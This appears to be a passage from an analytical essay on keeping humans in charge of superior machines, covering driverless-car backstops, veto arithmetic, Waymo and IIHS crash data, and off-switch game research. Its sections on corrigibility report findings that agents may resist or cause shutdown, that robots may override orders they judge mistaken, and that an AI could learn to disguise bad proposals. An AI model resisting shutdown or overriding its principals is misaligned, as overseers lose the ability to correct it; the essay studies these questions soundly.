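Keeping people in charge puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rivals are free to do otherwise. A law requiring a driver in every taxi would raise costs for the whole trade, and an inspector could enforce it by looking through the windscreen. It would be much harder to check that a reviewer had read code before approving it. National laws also don't apply abroad. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that one company stopping alone would mainly change who is in the lead. It adds that AI training is far easier to hide than missile silos. Rules that bind every competitor are therefore most practical for local, visible work such as driving a taxi, and least practical for software and military systems.

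### The deaths that a better machine would prevent

The moral argument is that if an AI drives or diagnoses better than a person, keeping the person in charge means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. This argument doesn't depend on competition. On Pratt's own figure of 35,000 road deaths a year, a machine twice as safe as human drivers would save 17,500 lives a year if it did all the driving. On this view, a preference for human control is justified only if it is worth that many lives.

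Keeping people at the wheel would cause fewer extra deaths if those drivers had a backstop. If it prevented 30 per cent of the deaths, 24,500 would remain, and human driving would mean 7,000 extra deaths a year. If it prevented half, there would be no extra deaths. The moral argument therefore depends on how much of the machine's ability a backstop can deliver, which has to be measured from crash data.

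*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. But the cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Researchers affiliated with Microsoft ran the test on a Microsoft system. The result shows that an AI can be much better at this kind of diagnostic puzzle, but not how many patients would live if the AI made the decisions in an ordinary clinic, where doctors look things up and ask each other for help.

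Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose the more careless half of drivers cause 31,500 of the 35,000 deaths and the careful half cause 3,500. A machine that halves the total and is equally safe in every car would cause 8,750 deaths in each group's cars. The careless drivers' cars would become much safer, but the careful drivers' cars would be two and a half times as deadly as before. The moral argument would then support replacing the careless drivers first.

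Rare failures are harder to weigh. If every car ran the same software, a single fault or a hacker could affect all of them at once. If there were a 1 in 50 chance each year of a fault that killed 100,000 people, it would cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year. That is far fewer than the 17,500 lives the machine saves, so a rare disaster would have to be enormous to outweigh the everyday benefit. But nobody would know the true odds beforehand. A fault with a 1 in 50 chance each year has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in ten years, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the software had no such fault. Keeping people at the wheel offers some protection, because somebody in each car could still drive if engineers had to switch the software off.

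## The case for keeping human authority while the machine does the work

A person can be in charge of a task without doing it. A taxi passenger chooses the destination, can change it halfway and can ask to stop, while the driver does the driving. In a driverless taxi, software replaces the driver and the passenger keeps the same control. Pratt, who wants the driver to keep steering, and his critics, who expect competition to end that, both treat being in charge as doing the task.

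The third view generalises from this passenger. It separates authority from execution. Authority is the right to set a goal, revise it and refuse a proposed way of reaching it, and execution is the work itself. This is a machine-primary design, so its supporters can accept most of the case that people will stop performing such tasks, but they deny that people must therefore lose control. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes authority over goals as a status that institutions confer under their own rules, distinct from any function a machine could take over. An AI may supply analysis and advice, but the person or body it works for still has to authorise the goal.

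In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend this division of labor in research, even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They argue that even an AI that knew people's values perfectly shouldn't choose the research questions, just as an AI that could predict an election with certainty couldn't replace the vote. The election result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. No improvement in AI would weaken this argument, but it works better for collective decisions than for private ones, since a passenger would have little reason to object to a taxi that always guessed the right destination.

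Some research systems already divide the work this way. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, which speeds up searching, experimenting and drafting, while people decide at five checkpoints: the topic, the idea, the experiments, submission, and ethics and authorship. BLAZE records who made each decision, when and why, so an auditor can find out who is accountable, though the record can't prove that the person understood what they approved.

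Naming a destination takes a few seconds per trip, so human authority over goals slows the work only a little. A veto over each step slows it more, because the machine has to propose each action and wait for an answer.

### Why an unsure machine gains by deferring

A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an act that is worth some amount U to a person. U may be negative, and the robot doesn't know it exactly. It has only a range of possible values and a probability for each. The robot tries to do as well as it can for the person, and it has three choices:

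- Act at once, bypassing the person, for a value of U.
- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Announce the act and wait. The person either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

Suppose the person knows whether U, the value of the robot's act, is positive, and allows the act only if it is. Waiting for the person's decision then gives U when the act is good and 0 when it is bad. Acting at once gives U in both cases, which is a loss when the act is bad. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once, and it is better whenever the robot sees some chance that the act is bad. It is also better than switching off whenever the robot sees some chance that the act is good.

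Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's designers. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If the assistant books without asking, the average value is 10. If it asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so the average value of asking is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

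If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain from asking falls to 0.5, but it stays above zero as long as any doubt remains.

The machine gains by waiting only because the person's answer gives it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. They also warn that an overconfident machine is hard to correct. Too much uncertainty, however, leaves the machine of little use, and the loss grows as it has more acts to choose from.

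### When obedience costs performance

People also press switches by mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would be almost no evidence of whether the car was driving badly.

Even a small error rate can have the same effect. In the second hotel example, suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. An assistant that is 90 per cent sure would do better, by its own estimate, to book without asking, even if Alice's answers were right 98 times in 100.

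Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers must do what Alice says, while one that only listens can book even if she says no. With errors at 2 per cent, listening is worth 40, because the assistant would book whatever her answer was, and deferring is worth slightly less. Listening may serve Alice well if the assistant is right about her, but it leaves her with no authority.

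Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two robots taking a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but doesn't always choose the best way to get it. The first robot obeys every order, so it can't do better than the person's own choices. The second treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best for that purpose. If its model of the person is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average in every round, and better over time unless the person always chooses perfectly. Its advantage eventually becomes larger with a more error-prone person, but takes longer to appear because worse orders are worse evidence.

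The result depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. In simulations where the model left out some of these features, the second robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually did better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect a faulty model. One version of their robot should nearly always agree with an order when that order is the only evidence it has. Engineers could therefore have it obey every order for a trial period and count how often it would have chosen the same action itself. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the model is missing something and that the robot should keep obeying. They advise aiming eventually for machines that decide when to obey, but erring towards obedience until the models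 are better.

### When a veto pays

A made-up case shows how good a person has to be for a veto to help. Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, where p is above one half. A machine that acts alone gets, on average:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Now give a person a veto, and suppose they judge correctly with probability q, whether the act is good or bad. A good act goes ahead with probability pq, and a bad one slips through with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the average is:

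10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

The veto changes the average result by 10(q − p), so it helps only if the person is right more often than the machine (q > p). When p is 0.6, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time raises the average from 2 to 4. When p is 0.95, the same person lowers it from 9 to 7.5, because the machine proposes few bad acts to catch and the person still refuses one good act in five.

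A veto can be limited to the doubtful acts. Suppose p = 0.99 for half of the machine's acts and p = 0.6 for the other half. The machine averages 5.9 acting alone, 5.95 if the same person can veto every act, and 6.9 if that person can veto only the doubtful half. This requires the machine to identify which of its acts are doubtful, which means it also decides when a person supervises it.

### What rescues the veto

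The calculation assumes that p is right, but a highly skilled machine may still misjudge what people want. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. By its own estimate, the 80 per cent reliable person's veto lowers the average from 9 to 7.5, so it would rather act alone. In fact, the veto doubles the average from 2 to 4.

Designers therefore can't rely on the machine to work out when to accept a veto. Neth argues that the off-switch model was attractive because the machine would always defer, so designers would not have to specify people's wishes correctly. Once the person's signals can mislead, deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those wishes, which are presumably just as hard to get right. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the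 press of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so.

People are also best placed to catch mistakes about their own wishes. Alice may know nothing about booking systems, but she probably knows better than the assistant whether she would enjoy the hotel. Her q can be high on that question and low on technical ones. This is a reason for people to keep authority over goals even after they stop checking methods.

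A veto is also worth more when mistakes do more harm. If a bad act loses 100 instead of 10 and p is 0.95, the machine acting alone averages 4.5, and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time raises this to 6.6. The person now needs to be right only about 66 per cent of the time for the veto to improve the average, instead of 95 per cent.

Some losses are so large that nothing afterwards can make up for them, so averages are a poor guide. Neth takes another example from Russell, of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. Suppose a machine attempts 20 acts, each with a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance that it avoids disaster in all 20 is 36 per cent. If a person stops four in five of the disastrous acts, that chance rises to 82 per cent. The person also refuses a fifth of the good acts, but the added safety is worth that loss here.

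Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a manager can either delegate to a better-informed subordinate or keep a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the manager typically does worse with a veto unless their interests conflict to an extreme degree. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replied that a veto can be better at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the subordinate from making poor proposals and such proposals are common enough. The simple calculation leaves out this effect because it holds p fixed. An AI trained on people's refusals might also make fewer bad proposals, but it could instead learn to make them look good.

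### A veto that nobody is competent to use

The most serious objection is that a person may hold a veto without the competence to use it. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the calculation above, someone who approves everything gets the same result as they would with no veto, but later. Someone who can't tell good acts from bad ones and guesses gets 10(p − 0.5), half of what the machine would achieve alone.

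Such a person may still take the blame, although *The Ineliminable Anchor* holds that responsibility must match actual control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. The paper's definition requires an overseer to be prepared for the role and able to substantially reduce the risk by intervening.

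Even a rational person may lack the information to use a veto well. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the original model's assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. They proved that if one party's information includes all of the other's, that party can decide alone without loss. A machine that observes everything the person observes therefore has no reason to defer.

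In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. Only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained was written for version 1 or version 2. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

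If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on version 2, which averages 1. The machine does better if it runs version 1 code without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asks only about version 2 code. That averages 1.75. But if the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2.

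Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely take sole charge. A good explanation from the machine can therefore turn a person's formal veto into a real one. A partial explanation may not, since they also found cases where limited communication made it best for the machine to defer less often. An advanced system may also base its decision on more information than a person could absorb.

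One reply to the objection is that judging an outcome may take less skill than producing it. A passenger who can't drive still knows whether the taxi has reached the right address. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that clinical trials can show that a treatment works before anyone can explain why. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The check can establish that a proof is correct even if no person understands it.

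But outcome checks have limits. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows, which helps only if the statement correctly expresses what people meant. A passenger can see that the taxi has arrived but may not know that it narrowly missed a cyclist. In a clinical trial, doctors can try a treatment on some patients before giving it to everyone, but nobody can try out an irreversible change to the whole planet that way. The reply is strongest where results appear quickly and mistakes can be undone, which are also the cases where a veto matters least. Experiments in which people or weaker AI models supervise stronger ones can test how far the reply applies to advanced AI.

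Heidari and Mohseni propose a practical way to tell whether a person's authority is real or a formality. Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or simply accepted the one an AI ranked first. They would have a named person answer for each choice and test, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, whether that person can defend it without the AI. Defending a choice may be harder for people who no longer do the work themselves, because the skill needed to challenge a decision can fade without practice.

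## How much of a better machine's ability a backstop can deliver

A person's veto over a machine helps only if the person judges the doubtful cases better than the machine does. In a human-primary design, the person acts and the machine holds the veto. Whether this is safer than letting the machine do the whole job depends on how many of the person's mistakes the machine can still correct when it steps in.

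### When a guarded driver is safer than a driverless car

For a car, the answer depends on four quantities:

- h is the number of dangerous situations the driver creates per million miles.
- m is the share of those situations that the backstop fails to resolve, so that they end in a crash.
- f is the number of crashes per million miles that the backstop causes through false interventions.
- a is the number of crashes per million miles that the machine would have if it did all the driving.

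The human-primary design is safer when:

h × m + f < a

Suppose a driver creates 100 dangerous situations per million miles, the backstop fails to resolve 2 per cent of them, and false interventions cause 0.5 crashes. The total is 100 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 2.5 crashes per million miles. That is better than a machine that would crash 5 times in the same distance, but worse than one that would crash once.

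Even an f of 0.5 requires a careful backstop. The software in the earlier example, which wrongly intervened in one check per million, would make 120 false interventions per million miles. To keep f at 0.5, no more than one in 240 of those interventions can end in a crash.

If the machine would crash once per million miles, the backstop has to reduce m to 0.005, resolving 199 of every 200 dangerous situations. If the machine's own crash rate is below f, the human-primary design is more dangerous than the machine alone, even with a backstop that never misses an emergency.

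Pratt's argument from shared software amounts to claiming that m and f fall along with a. If a machine that would crash 5 times per million miles improves so that all three numbers fall tenfold, the guarded driver has 0.25 crashes and the driverless car 0.5, so the driver keeps the same twofold advantage. But if m cannot fall below 0.01 however good the software becomes, the guarded driver has 1.05 crashes, about twice as many as the driverless car, and further progress in software cannot bring that number below 1.

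Drivers who expect a rescue may also drive less carefully or lose some of their skill, which would raise h. If h doubled to 200 in the original example, the total would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. Other road users create danger too, which adds crashes whether a guarded driver or the machine is driving, but it adds more for the guarded driver if the machine would have kept further away from them.

### Why some dangers appear too late to fix

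The lowest possible m depends on physics as well as software. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration d needs a distance of v²/(2d) to stop. Hard braking at 0.7 g (about 6.9 m/s²) stops a car in 14 metres from 50 km/h and 27.5 metres from 70 km/h.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, 20 metres ahead. If the software reacts instantly and the brakes reach full force at once, a car doing 50 km/h stops with 6 metres to spare, but a car doing 70 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. A delay of a fifth of a second would raise that impact speed to about 45 km/h. Eliminating the delay therefore cuts the impact speed by only about 8 km/h, and faster software can do no more because the vans hid the pedestrian until the car was too close to stop.

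Swerving sometimes helps, as in Toyota's demonstration with the vehicle that pulled out from behind parked cars, but only if there is a clear lane to swerve into. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, the crash became unavoidable when the driver chose to pass the vans at 70 km/h. A machine that had been driving from the start could have chosen a speed just under 60 km/h, at which the car could have stopped in time.

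The solution is to intervene earlier. Slowing from 70 to 60 km/h with gentle braking at 0.2 g takes about 26 metres, so the backstop would have to start braking some 46 metres before the place where the pedestrian steps out, when it can see only parked vans. It would have to slow down on every such street, and on almost all of them nobody would step out. By the usual definition, nearly all of these interventions would be false, because the driver's speed would have turned out to be fine.

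They would also make the software responsible for the car's speed on those streets. The same reasoning applies to the driver's other risky choices, such as following too closely. Each earlier intervention lowers m by taking over another part of driving, so the machine gradually becomes the driver.

### Letting expected results decide who acts

Engineers can have the software estimate how well each possible action would turn out and take over when its own action scores higher than the person's, so they don't have to write a separate rule for each kind of danger. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (Interventional Diffusion Assistance), McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a rule of this kind for simulated machines. The software, called a copilot, uses a technique called diffusion to turn a person's clumsy command into one closer to what an expert would do.

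At each moment, the system compares the person's action with the copilot's. It uses a value estimate, a prediction of how well the task will go if an expert carries on after that action. But the system doesn't know what the person is trying to achieve, so it makes the comparison for every possible goal:

A = (goals for which the copilot's action is better − goals for which the person's is better) / all goals

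The copilot takes over only when A = 1, meaning its action is better whatever the person wants. If a driver bears left at a fork in the road, the software doesn't interfere, because the driver may be heading somewhere on the left. It takes over if the driver steers at the barrier between the two roads, because that is the wrong action for every destination.

McMahan and colleagues prove that a person whose actions are close to the best possible does no worse with the system than without it. They also prove that when a person's actions are close to the worst possible, the result is no worse than under the copilot's policy. The theorem doesn't cover the wide range of ordinary competence in between.

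The guarantees also depend on a good value estimate. The researchers found that the estimate was poor in unfamiliar situations unless they started training runs from random positions. This would be a serious problem on the road, where emergencies are often unfamiliar.

The team tested the system on a simulated robot arm and on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Simulated players did better with IDA than alone or with a copilot that adjusted every command. Eight human participants also did better at Lunar Lander with the same takeover rule, reported more autonomy with it, and preferred it to the alternatives. The rule needs no adjustment for each person, because experts choose better actions than novices and so the copilot overrides them less.

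For the same reason, the person has less control as the copilot improves. A better copilot will more often find an action that beats the person's for every possible goal, even if the person's performance doesn't change. Under this rule, people keep control mainly because the software has to account for many goals they might have. A car with the destination in its navigation system has far fewer to account for. With only one, it would take over whenever its action was even slightly better.

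A designer could protect the person's role by letting the machine take over only when its action is better by a wide margin. Even then, the machine takes over more often as it improves. Suppose the driver's actions fall short of the machine's by 0 to 10 points, with every shortfall equally likely, and the machine takes over when the shortfall is above 8. It acts 20 per cent of the time. If the machine improves by 3 points, the shortfalls run from 3 to 13, and it acts 50 per cent of the time. If it improves by 8 points, it acts all the time, although the rule is the same and the driver is no worse than before.

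The designer could instead raise the margin to 11 after the 3-point improvement, which would hold takeovers at 20 per cent. But the average uncorrected shortfall would then rise from 3.2 points to 5.6, whereas with the old margin it would fall to about 2.8. As the machine gets better, the designer therefore has to accept a larger shortfall to preserve the person's share of control, or reduce that share to maintain the same standard of performance.

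Someone also has to decide what counts as a better action. Passing the parked vans at 60 km/h instead of 70 adds less than a second for every 100 metres. If the value estimate gives that time little weight, the software will slow the car on nearly every street with parked vehicles. Giving it a lot of weight leaves the driver in control of the speed and keeps m higher.

### A backstop that works in fighter aircraft

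Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a strong overriding backstop, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could still recover, the software rolls it upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

The designers worked from three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, so the system waits until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be of little use.

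The system has saved more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground until the software pulled it up. Skill and attention could not have helped him while he was unconscious.

Several features of the task keep both m and f low. The ground doesn't move, so a stored map can describe it accurately. One manoeuvre works in nearly every case, and the sky above the aircraft is usually empty. Hitting the ground serves none of the pilot's goals, so pulling up at the last moment easily meets McMahan and colleagues' condition for a takeover. A backstop in a car must deal with moving people and vehicles, needs a different manoeuvre for each emergency, and may have no clear space to steer into.

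Auto GCAS prevents one kind of crash and doesn't affect a pilot's choice of tactics or route. Its record of rescues shows that a backstop can deliver a superhuman ability at the moment it matters, but not whether an F-16 that flew itself would crash less often than one with a pilot and this system.

### What crash and claims records show

Car insurance data allow a rough estimate for the backstops already on sale. *New Swiss Re study* (Waymo, 2024) describes a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of liability claims for driverless cars and human drivers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's data from more than 500,000 claims.

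The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which had driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot warnings. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these newer cars. Those percentages imply that the newer cars would have had about 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims over the same distance. Their reduction in claims was therefore between a fifth and a quarter of Waymo's.

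This nearly measures what the inequality describes, because a liability claim is a rough sign of who caused a crash. But Waymo had only two injury claims, and both were still open. Newer cars may also attract different drivers and protect their occupants better, so assistance features may explain only part of the difference between newer cars and the rest. Waymo took part in the study and still describes it as under peer review.

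Waymo separately estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle in front. It says these are about a quarter of all crashes, so emergency braking alone would prevent about an eighth.

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. They had to deal with a mismatch in reporting, because operators of driverless cars had to tell the federal government about even trivial contacts, while people fail to report many real crashes to the police.

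The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Of the 736 usable reports, which came from several companies, they excluded 78 per cent as too minor. When they were unsure, they counted the crash against the driverless car.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this criterion in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

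The study also covers rear-end crashes, the kind that emergency braking is meant to prevent. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. This estimate rests on only two crashes, but even the low end of its statistical range is a 63 per cent reduction, compared with about 50 per cent for emergency braking. Some of the human-driven cars also already had emergency braking. For this kind of crash, then, a machine that drives the whole way appears to do better than a simple backstop. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference a more capable backstop could make up.

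In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate (4 per cent in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, because of rounding). But Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles there. With one crash, its rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, and with three, 55 per cent above. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate was 84 per cent below the human rate, according to its own data.

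Waymo's data for all its cities cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The reductions differ widely by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
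| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. A good backstop could prevent some of these, such as crashes caused by the driver turning across oncoming traffic, a move that Schwarting and colleagues' controller held back in simulation. When another driver runs a red light, the outcome depends more on how the car was already approaching the junction. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars are usually in front and much depends on the driver behind.

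Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because it drove from the outset, these figures don't measure how many crashes it could have prevented by taking over after the human driver had made the mistake.

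### What a backstop would have to achieve

The crash data make it possible to estimate how good a backstop has to be to match a driverless car. Nobody records how many dangerous situations drivers create, but the records do show how many end in a crash. If h counts only those, m is the share of ordinary drivers' crashes that would still happen with the backstop. Ignoring false interventions, the guarded driver matches the driverless car when m equals a/h:

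| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Highest m that matches Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.06 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A backstop would therefore have to prevent 68 per cent of all police-reportable crashes, 82 per cent of injury crashes and 95 per cent of the most serious ones. Emergency braking prevents only about an eighth of all crashes. The newer cars in the Swiss Re study did somewhat better, with about a fifth fewer property claims and a quarter fewer injury claims than the average car.

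The requirement gets harder to meet as crashes get worse, which fits poorly with Pratt's view that a backstop needs to handle only the worst cases. Speed may be part of the reason. A late intervention can make a crash less severe, as when the car hits the pedestrian at 37 km/h instead of 70, but a car that was already going slowly may avoid the crash. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because Waymo has had so few of them.

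### Objections to the comparison groups

Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when somebody was inside.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used crash reports from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) to estimate how much of the gap in injuries between human and driverless crashes comes from empty seats. About 66 per cent of comparable human crashes injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of driverless ones. Among crashes of occupied driverless cars, the share was 44 per cent, so empty seats explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Occupied cars may travel on different routes and at different times, so this correction is imperfect.

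Waymo has a good answer to the claim that empty seats produce most of the safety gain. It says that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries.

Waymo's mileage also includes driving with no passenger. If half its miles were empty, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, which is 37 per cent below the human figure of 4.06 instead of 68 per cent. A private car with a backstop always carries its driver, so 2.56 may be the fairer figure to compare it with. Teoh and colleagues note that neither Waymo nor the agencies that record human driving publish mileage by whether a passenger was in the car.

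The choice of human baseline matters even more. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS count 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the San Francisco area, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo's cars did not operate at the time. They also screened out Waymo's minor incidents, so the two estimates of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, 76 and 90 per cent, are closer than the baselines. Waymo is well ahead on both estimates, but the size of its lead depends on choices that reasonable researchers make differently.

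Both baselines include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that this compares the machine with how people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road in some of its research, but it can't turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. An attentive driver's h would be below average, so a less capable backstop might be enough for them, but a backstop would have to do far more for the drivers who cause the most crashes.

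The comparison also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban streets the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues and Waymo's data both exclude freeways, and Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Waymo's value of a is therefore unknown for a snowy country road. A driver there can't yet choose a driverless car, so the relevant comparison is between driving with a backstop and driving without one.

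The IIHS study is independent, but it relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, because no national rule requires companies to publish it. Jang avoids needing mileage by looking only at which vehicle hit the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. This comparison would be misleading if driverless cars braked so abruptly that others couldn't stop in time. Jang checked how often they were stationary when the crash happened and found no sign of this. Operators write the crash reports he used, though. Jang also found that a language model reading the reports often missed cases where the driverless car hit the other vehicle, so he took that information from the reports' standard fields.

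The mileage is too low to compare deaths. Pratt's figure of one road death per 100 million miles implies about 2.7 deaths over 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 7 per cent chance of recording none. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths, though it has for injuries.

### The comparison nobody has published

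Nobody appears to have published a crash rate for people driving on public roads with software of Level 4 quality as the backstop, which is the arrangement Pratt defends. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars that were not in driverless operation, but in those cars a person was supervising the software, not the other way around.

A large carmaker could run the missing test. If guarded drivers had 2 crashes per million miles and driverless cars had 1.28, a study with about 50 million miles in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would take 5,000 cars in each group, each driving 10,000 miles in a year, on the same roads and with the same software. Serious injuries are rarer, so distinguishing a rate of 0.05 per million miles from 0.01 would take about 300 million miles in each group.

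The carmaker would also need to record every takeover, including those that proved unnecessary. A low crash rate could come from software that steps in twice a year or from software that does a third of the driving, and only the first case would show that a person can stay in charge.

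## Whether a human's judgement adds anything to a better AI's

When an AI advises and a person decides, as is usual in medicine, a better AI improves the result only if the person uses its advice well. When the two agree, it makes no difference who has the final say, so whether the person improves on a better AI or makes the result worse depends on what they do when they disagree with it.

### Who is right when they disagree

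Suppose a task consists of yes-or-no questions. The AI answers 90 per cent of them correctly and the person 70 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning that a question one of them gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. On average, 100 questions then divide as follows:

- Both are right on 63.
- Only the AI is right on 27.
- Only the person is right on 7.
- Both are wrong on 3.

The person and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the person is right on 7 of those. Always following the AI gives 90 correct answers, and always knowing which of the two to trust would give 97. A person who overrides the AI in a random third of the disagreements corrects about two of its mistakes but replaces nine of its correct answers with wrong ones, so accuracy falls to about 83 per cent.

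A less accurate person can still help by choosing well when to override the AI. But there are 27 chances to override it incorrectly and only 7 to override it correctly, so the person has to be about four times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

If the AI improves to 99 per cent accuracy and the person stays the same, they still disagree on about 30 per cent of questions, so the person may not notice much change. But the person is right in only about 2 per cent of those disagreements, and has to be about 42 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one just to break even. Even perfect overriding would add only 0.7 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

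The same skill can therefore raise accuracy with one AI and lower it with a better one. Suppose the person overrides the AI only when they feel sure. They do so in five out of seven disagreements where they are right and one out of nine where they are wrong. With the AI that is 90 per cent accurate, they correct 5 mistakes in every 100 questions and introduce 3, which raises accuracy to 92 per cent. With the AI that is 99 per cent accurate, they correct 5 mistakes in every 1,000 questions and introduce 33, which lowers accuracy to 96.2 per cent.

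### What the experiments show on average

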